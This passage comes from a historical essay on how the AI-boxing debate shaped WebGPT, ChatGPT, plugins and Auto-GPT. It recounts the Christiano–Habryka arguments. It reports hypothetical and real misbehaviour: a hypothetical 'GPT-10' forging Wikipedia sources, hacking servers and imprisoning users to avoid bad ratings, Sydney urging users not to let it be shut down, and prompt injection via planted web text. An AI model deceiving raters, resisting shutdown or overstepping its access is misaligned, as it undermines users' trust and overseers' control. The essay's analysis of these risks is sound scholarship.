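Internet access was the standard example of what boxing was meant to prevent, so WebGPT shows what people who knew the arguments did once they had a real system to connect. The evidence is also better than usual. The team discussed the risk in its paper and thanked by name the people who had suggested the project. One of them, Paul Christiano, defended the decision the following year against a critic who knew the same arguments.

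### A browser made of text

GPT-3 often made things up when it needed obscure facts, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced WebGPT. People who rated its answers couldn't easily catch this, so training on their ratings might only teach a model to sound right. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to solve both problems in *WebGPT* by having the model look things up and quote its sources. Raters then only had to judge whether the quotations supported the answer.

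GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the team built a browser that worked entirely in words. At each step the software shows the model the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, and the model writes a command. If somebody asks why onions make people cry, a session might go like this:

| The model's command | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Search: why do onions make you cry | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results as text |
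| Click on link 3 | Opens the third result |
| Find in page: enzyme | Moves to the next place where the word appears |
| Quote: a sentence about the gas that onions release | Saves the sentence with the page's title and domain |
| Back | Returns to the search results |
| End: answer | Closes the browser |

The model can also scroll, or stop without answering if the question is nonsensical or controversial. The software ignores any command that isn't on its list. After at most 100 actions, the software gives the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model writes its answer. The software is a scaffold with much the same structure as the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, but it permits very few kinds of action.

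An ordinary GPT-3 isn't trained to use these commands, so contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the model was trained to imitate what they did. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the team used these comparisons to train a reward model. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the project needed some 5,000 hours of human work, compared with less than one hour for Hopper the robot's backflip.

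The team tried two ways of using the reward model. One was reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT. The other was to have the imitation-trained model answer each question 64 times, with a separate browsing session each time, and keep the highest-scoring answer. The second method worked better, even though it doesn't change the network. People preferred its answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the model can visit many more websites over 64 sessions, and the reward model can score the answers after the browsing is done. Combining the two methods added little, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the versions it used for its main results.

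People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred its answers, with the citations removed, to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. People do better than that, but every version of WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 on both measures, even though the smallest WebGPT had 760 million parameters, about 230 times fewer than the largest GPT-3. TruthfulQA probably overstates how truthful a system is when it reads search results, because Bing filters out many bad sources, but web access clearly helped a great deal.

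WebGPT still made strange mistakes. When someone asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, it found a page to support the claim that wishes come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues warned that their method encouraged the model to pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources were unrepresentative. One possible remedy they suggested was debate, in which a second AI looks for evidence on the other side. They also worried that citations would make wrong answers look more authoritative.

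### The Wikipedia example

The paper has a short section on the risks of live web access. In its main example, a model that could fill in web forms, which WebGPT could not, might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it as evidence. Human demonstrators would not do this, but Nakano and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model ever tried it by chance, because a rater would see a claim with a reliable-looking source.

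Choosing the best of 64 answers could have a similar effect without further training. Suppose the model forges a source in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of 64 answers contains a forgery is 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%. If the reward model always scores the forgery highest, forgeries would appear in about 6% of final answers instead of 0.1%.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk to be very low. WebGPT could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links, and it was nowhere near capable enough to get around those limits. They cited Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the idea that a better system might do so, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the possibility that much more capable models would pose much more serious risks. They argued that as models improved, the burden of proof for giving them web access should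 rise, "even at train time". They also suggested tripwires, tests meant to detect early on if a model exploits its access.

Following a link can have side effects. In a LessWrong discussion of WebGPT, a commenter pointed out that the type of request a browser sends when it follows a link isn't supposed to change anything, but that many websites ignore this rule. Following links has logged people out, deleted their files and banned other users. Such links mostly matter to someone who is signed in with special permissions, so they don't undermine the team's conclusion about WebGPT, but they show how hard it is to give an AI read-only access to the web.

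This section of the paper is the clearest sign so far that the older debate had reached an OpenAI product team. The team stated its reasoning at the time and cited Bostrom for it, but the reasoning doesn't seem to have changed the design. Nakano and colleagues gave the browser's inability to fill in forms as a reason the risk was low, but they didn't say they had left that ability out because of the risk. A system that answers questions from Reddit doesn't need to fill in forms, so a team that had never heard of Bostrom would probably have built the same browser.

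The rule about the burden of proof could have required sacrifices later, but it left open how much proof would be enough for a given level of ability and who would decide.

### Safety researchers suggested the project

The WebGPT paper's acknowledgements thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano "in particular for suggesting the project", and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors in language models. All three were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. This links the safety debate directly to WebGPT's designers, but the influence was towards connecting a language model to the internet.

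Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, explained its motive in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an interview by the science writer Chris Patrick and a colleague. If people can't tell whether an answer is true, they may reward a model for deceiving them, and a much more capable model would be good at deceiving them. He imagined a future "GPT-10" that edits Wikipedia to support its wrong answers. When its users stop it, it breaks into Wikipedia's servers, and finally it locks the users in prison so that they can't give it a bad rating.

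"I think most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice," Hilton said. He expected researchers to learn general skills from making a present-day model truthful, and to use them on each later model. The Wikipedia scenario was both a possible danger of web access and part of the reason for the project, since citations were meant to help people notice deception.

In an earlier forum post, Hilton had answered the worry about letting AI "out of the box". He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only very strict limits would make much difference, and these would make research expensive. He also argued that early mistakes would reveal problems while the stakes were low. But he saw training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world as a bright line, and said people should think carefully before crossing it.

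### Would a box have helped?

In 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to WebGPT in the comments on another of Hilton's posts. He called it approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", and thought this was one of the worst directions AI research could take. He accepted that connecting GPT-3 to the web wasn't dangerous at the model's current level of ability, but he worried that other developers would copy the approach with better models. He said the start-up Adept already seemed to be doing something similar.

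Habryka had two more specific complaints. He argued that a system does better on the web by acting like an agent, so training there would tend to produce one. He also argued that many actions on the web have permanent effects, so supervisors can't simply undo a mistake. He answered Hilton's point about cost by saying that boxing was bound to be costly and that OpenAI's job was to set an example by doing it anyway.

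His description fits some versions of WebGPT better than others. OpenAI trained some versions by reinforcement learning with live web access, but the most successful version was trained only to imitate people and then chose among its own attempts. In the three senses of "agent", WebGPT was clearly more connected than GPT-3 and behaved more like an agent while it searched, but its best version relied less on reinforcement learning than InstructGPT did. Habryka was more concerned about where the research would lead, and his objection is stronger on that point, because Nakano and colleagues had treated reinforcement learning as an obvious thing to try.

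Christiano disagreed about the value of keeping an AI offline. He argued that an AI smart enough to cause a catastrophe with internet access could very likely cause one without it, since it would have access to its developers' systems and would be helping to improve their AI. Keeping it offline would give its developers a false sense of safety, he said, and a single leak could be disastrous. He thought most of the danger would come from very intelligent models whose reasoning nobody understood, so the priority should be to avoid needing them.

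This led Christiano to a trade-off that earlier defenders of tool AI had mostly ignored. A company that wants answers of a certain quality can use a modest model that looks things up or a more intelligent one that works from memory. Christiano preferred the first, saying that "we really want dumber models doing more useful things". A restriction that makes a model less useful may push developers to build a smarter one to compensate. The results on TruthfulQA support the first part of this argument, that looking things up can make up for a weaker model, since a very small model with a browser was more truthful than a huge one without a browser.

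The second half is weaker, because it depends on usefulness being fixed. A company that profits from web access has no reason to stop making its models more intelligent, and can spend the profits on doing so. Web access might then increase both the models' reach and their intelligence. Habryka made a version of this point when he said that WebGPT might greatly increase the economic returns from AI. Christiano took this more seriously than the danger of connecting the model to the internet. He said he could imagine that publication had done more harm than good by attracting interest to the field, though he didn't believe it had.

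They also disagreed about what counts as a useful precedent. Habryka thought that if WebGPT was meant to reveal problems early, OpenAI should have used strong safeguards and stated clearly that such work would soon have to stop. Christiano replied that if a successor to WebGPT were caught cheating for a higher score, people would learn more from that example than from a habit of keeping weak models offline. His argument depends on people becoming more careful after seeing the example, and neither of them had much evidence about how companies would react.

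Christiano's account of what happened before the project is the most valuable part of the exchange for judging influence. He said the WebGPT team asked him early on whether the risks were significant, and he told them the case for going ahead was overwhelming. He believed the research probably wouldn't have happened if there had been more convincing arguments that it was harmful.

If that is right, the debate could have stopped WebGPT but didn't, because the people who knew the debate best found the argument for boxing unconvincing. Christiano thought this particular restraint added very little safety. He did not say that restraint was pointless because somebody else would connect a model anyway, which is the kind of discouragement Gwern's essay might have caused.

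His account should be treated with caution. Christiano had helped to suggest WebGPT, so he was an odd choice to judge whether it should go ahead. The account of the conversation was also given from memory, after the work had attracted criticism. Its claim about what the team would have done is hard to check because the team never had to do it. Still, the paper's section on web access confirms that the team had thought about the risk before publication.

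### "Aren't independent agents"

On 24 August 2022, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan to build AI systems that would help people do alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote it, and Schulman and Wu had also worked on WebGPT. In a passage that sounds a lot like the case for tool AI, they wrote that language models "out of the box" are not independent agents and don't pursue their own goals in the world, and that the models don't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research.

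In the argument over WebGPT, Habryka cited this passage as evidence that OpenAI was relying on boxing, after another participant had said that hardly anyone at the leading laboratories was interested in extensive boxing. That participant took the passage to mean that OpenAI might keep a model offline during training to help make it trustworthy, which is different from building an untrustworthy model and relying on the box to contain it.

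The plan doesn't commit OpenAI to a strict box or to avoiding agents. The word "unrestricted" allows for access like WebGPT's. Two sentences later, the plan names future versions of WebGPT as a possible foundation for its research assistants, along with InstructGPT and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Elsewhere it describes a model that browses the web to help people check facts. The phrase "out of the box" refers to a model before further training, but the plan's main technique was RLHF, a form of further training that Bengio and colleagues later named as a source of goals.

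The passage was also written too late to explain why OpenAI was building language models. GPT-3 was already two years old, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had finished training early in 2022. The passage therefore looks more like a justification for using something OpenAI already had than the reason for building it.

The plan may still have been sincere. OpenAI had a real choice about which AI to use for alignment research, and it gave several reasons for choosing language models. They had learned a lot about human values from the internet, and researchers could frame much of their work as language or coding problems. OpenAI also thought that an AI skilled only in the relevant subjects would be easier to align than a general one. Like Karnofsky in 2012, it hoped that a more limited system would help people make a more powerful one safe. But none of this required OpenAI to give up a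 product or leave out a feature. The plan had no rule against training the assistants to act for themselves, which it would have needed to show restraint.

### Why the next version was a chat assistant

Schulman later described ChatGPT's origins in a podcast interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. After GPT-3, OpenAI worked mainly on instruction-following models such as InstructGPT. Working on WebGPT, a separate project, convinced Schulman that question-answering belonged in a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and an assistant sometimes has to ask what an unclear question means.

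Hilton spent the first half of 2022 making a chat version of WebGPT, according to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*. He then left for the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and handed the work to Schulman. ChatGPT therefore descends directly from a project that safety researchers had suggested, although the project changed a great deal in later versions.

The team built the chat assistant on GPT-3.5 and soon found that it was good at helping with code, Schulman told Patel. They let friends and family try it and considered releasing it. Then GPT-4 finished training in August, and its first instruction-following versions were so impressive that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. Those versions were also unreliable and sometimes "pretty unhinged". Schulman's team kept working on chat and eventually combined the chat and instruction-following training data.

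Schulman gave a practical reason why chat worked better. The earlier models had to complete a text in a helpful way, which was a vague task for both the models and the people writing examples for them. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the writers could give the chat model more consistent examples, and it developed a more consistent personality.

The chat models were also better at recognising their limits, though an early version would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when it could do neither. Researchers at Anthropic had worried in 2021 that an assistant might imply it could book a flight. OpenAI fixed the problem with roughly 30 examples of the model explaining what it couldn't do, and the improvement extended to abilities the examples didn't mention. In the train example, an assistant with this fix would say that it can't buy tickets instead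 of inventing a booking number. It couldn't buy a ticket before the fix either, so the change made it more honest about being a tool without making it any less of an agent.

The chat assistant could browse the web for part of its development, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without this feature. Schulman said the team played browsing down because "the model's internal knowledge was so good" that browsing no longer added much of interest. By this account, ChatGPT stayed offline because of performance, although the result resembles the restraint that people worried about web access had asked for. Its lack of web access, which was its most tool-like feature, therefore fails the third test of influence.

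It was also a small setback for Christiano's trade-off, since he had wanted less intelligent models to make up for what they didn't know by looking things up. OpenAI found that a more intelligent model could answer well enough from memory, and dropped browsing. It brought browsing back in 2023 through plugins.

Schulman was speaking well after the release, and one engineer's memory may leave out other considerations, such as the cost of searches or the fear of embarrassing results. But he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive when he gave quality as the reason ChatGPT didn't browse, and he knew the argument that a model that acts is riskier than one that only answers. In the same interview, he said RLHF felt very safe to him, but that training a model to carry out a long series of actions with tools might give it an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" along the way.

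### Meta and Google had similar ideas

Other companies had already tried connecting language models to the web and making them conversational before OpenAI did so with WebGPT and ChatGPT, so these features may not have come from the safety debate.

Facebook AI Research published a language model with access to a search engine about six months before WebGPT. One of its components turned the conversation so far into a search query. A search engine returned a set number of documents, and the model used them to write its reply. Unlike WebGPT, it couldn't decide to open a link, look for a word on the page or try a different search. A commenter in the dispute over WebGPT cited this work as some evidence that OpenAI had followed the field instead of leading it, but acknowledged that the risks were different.

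Other researchers had used methods closer to WebGPT's. Nakano and colleagues cite a 2021 project by Adolphs and others that used imitation and reinforcement learning to train a system to find short answers through a series of searches. Earlier work, including World of Bits, had trained programs to operate a web browser for other purposes. Someone would surely have combined these ideas with a large language model before long. Safety researchers may have made this happen sooner, and they probably influenced WebGPT's emphasis on quotations that people could check.

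Google had described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. Schulman told Patel that they were very good at chat, but that their published examples were mostly for fun. He said the models would adopt and keep up a character, and were less able to help someone reorganise code. He considered them base models specialised for conversation. Google had thus arrived through entertainment at a system that talks and leaves action to people, which makes it hard to credit the form of ChatGPT to the case for oracle AI.

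OpenAI's advantage seems to have been in training a chatbot to be useful. Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public service for customising models. Schulman said someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but it would have taken real work. Slightly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another instruction-following model trained by reinforcement learning. Schulman thought that model with a chat window attached would have been "decently close", although it was better at poetry and worse at facts than ChatGPT.

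### Did RLHF speed things up?

After ChatGPT's success, some people who worried about AI blamed RLHF for making language models profitable. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method. He had wanted to study more ambitious ways of supervising AI, such as debate and amplification, but these also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical. He meant RLHF to show that this kind of learning could work, so that people would take the harder problems seriously.

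He also argued that RLHF mattered less commercially than people thought. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in total during those years, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

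Some critics preferred pure text prediction to RLHF because they thought it was safer, an argument that resembles the case for tool AI. Christiano answered it as he had answered the case for boxing. He thought a model trained without RLHF would probably be at least as dangerous as an equally useful model trained with it, though he was uncertain and wanted experiments. He also considered it unrealistic to hope that RLHF would go unused because nobody had thought of it.

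Habryka replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with most of that effect. He said Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

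Christiano thought other differences were more important. GPT-3.5 was much better than GPT-3, and ChatGPT was designed for ordinary users and easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how far language models had come, so almost any good demonstration would have shocked them.

Their disagreement over money turned out to be smaller than it looked once they compared assumptions. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI. He also worried about effects other than timing, such as the entry of two huge companies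 that he considered less careful than the existing laboratories.

These are rough guesses by two people who already disagreed. They cover the whole release, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller. The question of who else would have used the method is easier to examine. Christiano's best example was Schulman, who he thought would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and made something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an outsider, because Schulman was also motivated partly by safety. Habryka was right, by the standard of the fourth test, to ask for a team with no connection to Christiano.

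A possible comparison is the chatbot that Microsoft released soon afterwards in its Bing search engine. It called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka pointed to a guess by Gwern that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, he argued, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. This would be strong evidence if the guess was correct, but Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. For example, it could search the web, and some users planted text for it to find.

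Schulman's answer to Patel falls between the two positions. He doubted that training once on human-written conversations would have been enough to make ChatGPT, because it is hard to train a model to imitate text that it wouldn't have produced itself. Without reinforcement learning, he said, a developer would need several rounds of having people correct the model's answers and training it on the corrections. That is slower and more laborious than Christiano's "nearly as well" suggests, but any company that could afford a model like GPT-3.5 could also have afforded this.

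## 2023–mid-2024: chat assistants are given tools and run in loops

ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Less than four months later, OpenAI began connecting it to the web and to other companies' services. Within another week, a programmer outside the big laboratories published software that ran OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, in a loop. The agents of this period were mostly chat assistants with ordinary software around them, so people no longer needed a laboratory to turn a tool into an agent.

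### The scaffold, step by step

Many scaffolds followed ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a thought before each action, and the software returns the action's result as an observation.

Suppose the secretary of a choir types: "Find a hall for our concert on 12 May for under £200." The software puts instructions in front of this request, which list the three commands the model can use: search, open and finish. The rest might go like this:

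| Part of the loop | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I need to know which halls are nearby and what they charge. | Model |
| Action | Search: hall hire Leith | Model |
| Observation | Harbour Hall £240, Mill Rooms £150 | Ordinary code, which ran the search |
| Thought | Mill Rooms is within the budget, but it may not be free. | Model |
| Action | Open: Mill Rooms calendar | Model |
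| Observation | 12 May: available | Ordinary code, which fetched the page |
| Action | Finish: Mill Rooms is free on 12 May and costs £150. | Model |

The scaffold itself is short:

```
1  text = instructions + request
2  repeat at most 20 times:
3      reply = model(text)
4      command = read_command(reply)
5      if command is finish, show the answer and stop
6      result = run(command)
7      text = text + reply + result
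```

Only line 3 uses the neural network. The model keeps no memory between calls, so line 7 builds up a record for it to read each time. The software also has to stop the model after each action. Otherwise the model, which predicts text, will write the observation too, inventing a hall and a price, because an observation usually follows an action in such a text.

As written, this is a tool, because the secretary reads the answer and decides whether to book. A developer who wants an agent can add a fourth command, "email", and code that sends whatever the model writes. Anyone who paid for access to a model could now make Karnofsky's choice between "report" and "execute" by adding or omitting a command.

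These agents were weakest at long tasks. If each step has a 95% chance of going right and nobody can repair a mistake, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if each step has a 99% chance. A slightly better model can therefore make a useless scaffold quite useful.

### From GPT-3 to Toolformer

Gwern recalled that in June 2020, within a few weeks of getting access to GPT-3, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Christiano noted that several people independently discovered in the first two months that GPT-3 could write out its reasoning before answering. The idea didn't spread at first, partly because it didn't yet work very well.

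Companies followed. The start-up Adept, which Habryka had worried about in 2022, existed solely to build language-model agents that could operate software for people. Google gave its chatbot LaMDA access to the web. In February 2023 researchers at Meta published Toolformer, a language model that had learned when to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools.

Toolformer's training needed no human ratings. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software kept for training only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. In the sentence "40 singers paid £6 each, which came to £240", the software would keep a call to a calculator just before the total but remove a call to a calendar, which would not help predict it. Meta's researchers wanted better predictions, and connecting the model to tools produced them. Their work is good evidence that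 developers would have given language models tools even if no one had written about oracles.

### Plugins and what OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that "another process" is needed to carry out the instructions in a language model's text. A plugin provided that process. For example, when a user switched on the plugin for a restaurant-booking service, the software added a description of the service's commands to the conversation, and ChatGPT could then write requests for the service to carry out.

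In the announcement, OpenAI gave demand as a reason, since users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. It also discussed the dangers at length, warning that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and help people commit fraud. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. They had also managed prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page.

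| Part | What it let ChatGPT do | What OpenAI restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Search with Bing, open pages and cite them | It could fetch pages but not submit forms, and it ran separately from OpenAI's other systems |
| Code interpreter | Run programs it had written, using files from the user | The programs had no internet access and limited time and computing power |
| Other companies' plugins | Use services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier | Users chose which to switch on, and OpenAI gave access to a small group first |

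The browser had nearly the same limits as WebGPT, which OpenAI named in the announcement as a forerunner, but OpenAI now gave safety as the reason. It said that leaving out form submission and similar operations avoided some security and safety problems, although it admitted that a browser that only fetches pages still carries risks. The list of contributors includes Hilton and Schulman, who had both worked on WebGPT. This restriction therefore meets the tests of a stated reason and a traceable route, which the design of WebGPT's browser did not clearly meet.

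The code interpreter comes closer to passing the third test. OpenAI acknowledged that keeping it offline made it less useful, and called this "the right initial tradeoff". This is boxing applied to a commercial product. But a company that had never heard of boxing would probably have done the same, because customers could otherwise use its computers to attack other people's. Separating untrusted programs from the network is ordinary security practice, so the restriction is weak evidence that the safety debate influenced OpenAI.

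The restrictions also had a large gap. The browser couldn't fill in a hall's booking form for the choir, but Zapier's plugin, which linked ChatGPT to a user's other accounts, could email the hall. OpenAI described such plugins as a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the world. That may be a fair description of a plugin with a few well-defined commands, but in the announcement OpenAI set no limit on what plugins might do in combination.

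Nakano and colleagues had written in 2021 that the burden of proof for web access should rise as models improved. GPT-4 was much more capable than the models they had used, but OpenAI set no standard of proof in the announcement. It described the problems it had found, the safeguards it had added and its plan to learn from a gradual release. This approach is a reasonable way to find faults that can be fixed later, and Hilton had justified early web access on the same grounds, but it does not prove safety in advance.

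Critics of the launch admitted that much of the danger already existed. Developers could already connect OpenAI's models to anything through its paid service, so withholding plugins would not have isolated GPT-4 from other software. Plugins mainly made the connection easier for people who couldn't program. According to Wolfram, which made one of the first plugins, OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to recognise when to call them. This was a small move towards training models as agents, as well as deploying them that way.

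One commenter on LessWrong blamed the safety debate itself for developers not keeping AI contained. In this account, people proposed keeping dangerous AI in a box, Yudkowsky persuaded them that a box wouldn't hold a superintelligence, and the developers of the 2020s concluded that boxing wasn't worth the trouble. Another commenter had proposed testing advanced AI in a sealed simulation. People worried about AI dismissed the idea because it wouldn't work at the highest levels of intelligence, but some of them came round to it a few months later, when they saw what companies were doing.

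This is a more specific version of the theory that the debate discouraged restraint. The second story shows that the debate discouraged at least one person. But neither commenter had evidence from inside OpenAI, and customer demand for web access was enough reason for the company not to isolate its models from the internet, even without Yudkowsky's influence.

In mid-2023 there was much more demand for plugins that looked things up or did calculations than for plugins that acted in the outside world. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins had not yet found a market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but hadn't kept using any of the plugins from other companies. He quoted the explanation that someone who knows what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. The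 choir's secretary, for example, might find it quicker to fill in the form than to explain the booking to ChatGPT. With demand like this, a company could sell something close to a tool without giving up much business.

### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT appeared on 30 March 2023. A user gave it a role and a few goals, and it called GPT-4 repeatedly to divide the goals into tasks, choose the next one and criticise its own plan. It could search the web, write files and start more copies of the model. By default it asked for approval before each action, but the user could switch this off.

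Auto-GPT became hugely popular but rarely finished anything difficult. Christiano wrote that it and similar tools had caught on before they worked. Habryka said he knew of almost no task where dividing the work among separate calls to a model worked better than writing a good prompt. Another participant pointed him to Voyager, a scaffold that played the game *Minecraft* by having GPT-4 write small programs. Its developers had removed parts one at a time and found that they mattered. Habryka accepted the example.

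Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that a simple loop would turn a good predictor into an agent. In 2023 thousands of people ran that loop. Tallinn was right that the programming was simple, but the agents worked less well than he expected, at least with the predictors then available. His argument about how people would behave held up better. Karnofsky had doubted that anyone sensible would connect a powerful general AI to the world without great confidence that it was safe. With Auto-GPT, people connected GPT-4 to the world for fun, and somebody gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. Karnofsky could reply that GPT-4 was too weak to count, and that people would be more careful with a system that could succeed.

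Safety researchers also built agents in this period. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities, gave language models scaffolds to see how much they could do without help. According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, a person approved every action on the web, but experimenters sometimes let the agent take several routine steps elsewhere before checking. Even these researchers found it tedious to approve everything, much as Yudkowsky had predicted, but they kept the check where they thought it mattered most.

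### Scoring the forecasts in April 2023

Nine days after Auto-GPT appeared, Ben West posted *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking who had been right in 2012. He asked partly to learn whether plans for safe AI could rely on AI being more like a tool. In the replies, JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since the new systems were so general and yet "extremely non-agentic". Addison would have expected such broad ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, Addison thought Karnofsky's narrower claim, that general AI need not be an agent, had predicted the world of 2023 quite well.

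Habryka disagreed about the facts. He argued that language models predict what people write, and people are agents. He pointed to Microsoft's Sydney, which had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Addison answered that this was very little agency for something that could pass a law school entrance exam, and that ARC Evals had needed to coax GPT-4 into doing things it should have done easily.

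They were looking at different kinds of behaviour. Sydney could talk like something with goals, as a good imitator of people would be expected to. Keeping to a goal through a long series of obstacles is closer to what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had argued about, and GPT-4 was bad at it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a participant who then worked at OpenAI, expected agents unless people coordinated to prevent them. Another participant, RobertM, thought the question mattered little for safety. He argued that a system that could make better plans than any human for changing the world would be dangerous whether or not it could carry them out itself. If its developers declined to connect it, he wrote, "the people will do it themselves, and quickly, too." Auto-GPT had just shown that this was true, provided developers sell access to the model.

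April 2023 was too early to score a forecast about general AI, as several participants said. But the scores did show a real failure of prediction, because hardly anyone in the older debate had described a system that could discuss almost any subject but couldn't reliably complete an afternoon's worth of routine tasks.

### A forklift for intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offered an explanation for this in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He compared a large text predictor to a forklift, which has no goals of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter can. He suggested that the predictor adds intelligence to whoever uses it, including another AI.

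His argument rested on an estimate that building the passive predictor took 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5, and that later training and prompts were a thin layer on top. He doubted that anyone could train such a model by having it act and wait for rewards. At one action per second, his example of 3.6 trillion training steps would take a single system about 114,000 years. Developers can run many copies at once, but reading existing text still takes far fewer resources.

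Barak expected agents to be useful and thought humans need not always be in the loop. He thought that if most of an agent's intelligence came from a predictor anybody could use, many agents with competing aims were more likely than one that dominated the rest. He added that having many agents might not be any safer.

Kokotajlo replied that the predictor could very easily become part of an agent, and that competition would push developers to make it one. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter said that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, which safety theorists had failed to predict. Gwern went further than Kokotajlo, replying that the models had an enormous amount of agency because they had learned from text written by agents, could write plans that nobody had requested, and could control robots without further training. As evidence of economic pressure, Gwern cited the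 command-line experiment of 2020, Adept and the plugins. The commenter conceded that the models used tools when they had them, but saw no sign that they wanted to change the world, since they responded to a prompt and then stopped.

Barak's figures support Karnofsky on one point, since passive learning had produced most of the ability. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, because a small amount of further training can determine how a model uses that ability. InstructGPT's extra training was also a small share of the total, yet it taught GPT-3 to follow instructions. The proportion also described the models of 2023, and developers could change it by doing more to train models to act.

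### The case for agents with readable plans

In 2023, several people who took the dangers of AI seriously argued that agents like Auto-GPT were good news. If most of the intelligence was passive and the agency came from a scaffold, the scaffold might be the safest place for the agency.

Christiano made this case in July, while defending ARC Evals' practice of publishing what it learned about agents. He wrote that a system like Auto-GPT pursues a goal through steps a person would rate highly, and that a model's guess about what people would do affects every step. He added that people can read the messages passed between the system's parts. He also repeated his argument for WebGPT, that making weak models more useful reduces the need for stronger ones. He noted that he had described such systems in 2015 and 2016, and his approval-directed agent of 2014 was also a loop around a question-answerer.

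Christiano also worried about an "overhang". Companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents, so a sudden increase in spending on agents could produce an abrupt jump in ability. Suppose better agents now bring powerful AI one day closer, but also use up easy improvements and so slow later progress by half a day. Christiano guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, so the half-day gained later would make up for the day lost now. He was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents was good or bad overall. He leaned slightly towards good, but advised against doing it deliberately.

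Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written widely on risks from AI, described three ways a system could become an agent. It might imitate an agent it had read about, which he considered a minor worry. Training might select it for getting things done, which he found frightening because its developers wouldn't know what goals it had picked up. Or programmers might build the agency in with a scaffold. In the choir's case, anyone could open the record, read the goal and each thought, and change them.

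He therefore proposed that developers could train models to be truthful and helpful in individual answers, but should avoid training them to succeed at large tasks in the outside world. He thought this might be politically achievable because scaffolds offered a good substitute for such training. He also saw that the two sources of agency could combine badly. A model that had acquired goals in training might have reasons to write misleading thoughts, which would make the readable record much less useful.

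In 2012, defenders of tool AI wanted to keep AI from acting. Cotton-Barratt would have let it act but restricted how developers trained it. Of the three meanings of "agent", being connected to tools had become acceptable, and being trained as an agent had become the one to avoid.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, made the strongest claim. Its main example was a simulated village whose inhabitants were programs built around GPT-3.5. Each kept a written list of memories, scored them for importance and made a new plan every day. One inhabitant started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the neighbours for votes.

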